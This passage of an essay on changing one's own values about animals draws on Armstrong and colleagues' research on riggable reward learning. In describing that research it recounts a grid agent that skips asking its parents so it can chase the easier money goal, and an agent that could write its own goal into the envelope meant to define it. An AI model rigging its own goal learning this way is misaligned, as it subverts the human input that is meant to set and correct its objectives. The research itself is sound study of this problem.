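They also trained simple programs on a small grid containing two parents, some money and a stethoscope. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked. An agent that asked neither treated banking and medicine as equally likely to be its goal, so it went straight for the money, for an expected score of 4.9. Judged by the goal it would have learned by asking, it scored −0.1, when fetching the stethoscope would have scored 0.9. Not asking the parents is uncomfortably similar to what committed meat eaters did when they closed windows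 about pigs faster than other people.

### Abstaining in order to judge better

A woman thinks there is a 50% chance that hens matter enough to change where she gives her money. Before learning anything more, she expects to be 80% sure after a year without meat and 40% sure after another year of eating it. By Armstrong and colleagues' definition, her learning is riggable because what she should expect to conclude depends on what she does. Abstaining looks like a child choosing to ask the parent who will give the answer she wants.

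But she is also choosing a parent if she keeps eating meat. The definition applies to the whole process, so it doesn't identify which year would distort her view. A process with this fault could lead her to the truth in one year and away from it in the other. Her predictions also violate London and Mohseni's condition that a person must not expect clarification to move her valuations in a known direction. If she trusted both years equally, no single present opinion would fit both.

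Someone changing her own values needs a way to tell whether she is removing a bias or deciding the verdict in advance. For example, if a judge owns shares in a company that is being sued, selling them removes a reason to favour the company, and nobody can tell from the sale how she will rule. If she also buys shares in the firm that is suing, she gains a reason to favour that firm instead. Either way she is no longer biased towards the company, but her ruling is more likely to be right only if she just sells.

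Giving up meat can be like selling the shares, because the woman no longer needs to think badly of hens to enjoy her dinner. It can also be like buying shares on the other side, because she may acquire vegan friends, pride in what she has given up and a revulsion at meat, all of which would make it painful to conclude that hens don't matter. Deliberately giving herself a disgust reaction would mostly be like buying those shares, since it would push her towards one verdict on every piece of meat, whatever anyone discovered about the animal.

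In the formal model, the child steers towards banking because that goal is easier to satisfy, and a meat eater who avoids documentaries has the same incentive. A woman who expects to end up caring more about hens is taking on a goal that is harder to satisfy, which counts slightly in her favour, though she could still be after something easy, such as her friends' approval. Kwa's wish to remove any disgust he had would make things easier for him, so he would have more reason to check it, though the easier conclusion is sometimes true.

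She could check which animals her sympathy has grown for. If it grew for hens and pigs but not for mussels, which have no brain, that would suggest she was responding to signs that an animal can feel. St Jules's diet reflects a similar distinction. If she came to feel just as strongly about every forbidden food, loyalty to her diet would be a likelier explanation. She could also check whether she had become more accurate about things scientists can measure, such as what pigs can learn, including facts that make pigs seem less clever than vegans tend to suppose.

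Armstrong and colleagues have a more general remedy. Suppose someone tells a new agent to pursue the goal that a person will write down and put in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write its own goal instead. If it is told to pursue the goal that a person would have written had nobody switched the agent on, writing its own goal achieves nothing. The learning is then uninfluenceable, because the goal depends on a situation that the agent can't affect.

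The human equivalent would be to ask what she would think of hens if she had no stake in whether she ate them. That is probably the right question, but she has to choose which version of herself to imagine, and one raised on a vegetarian commune might answer differently from one raised on a poultry farm. The programs on the grid had the same limitation, because Armstrong and colleagues had to stipulate that the mother's answer was correct before they could say which agents had gone wrong.

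They also mention a simpler version, in which the agent pursues a goal that somebody wrote an hour ago. Kwa could adapt this to his month without beef. If he wrote down his present opinion of cows and promised to keep it, he would preserve whatever is wrong with it. The Russian nobleman's promise had the same problem. It would be better for Kwa to write down, before the month begins, what he would count as evidence that he had been too hard or too soft on cows, and give the list to a friend. Then he won't be able to change what he agreed to look for, though he may feel differently about cows by February.
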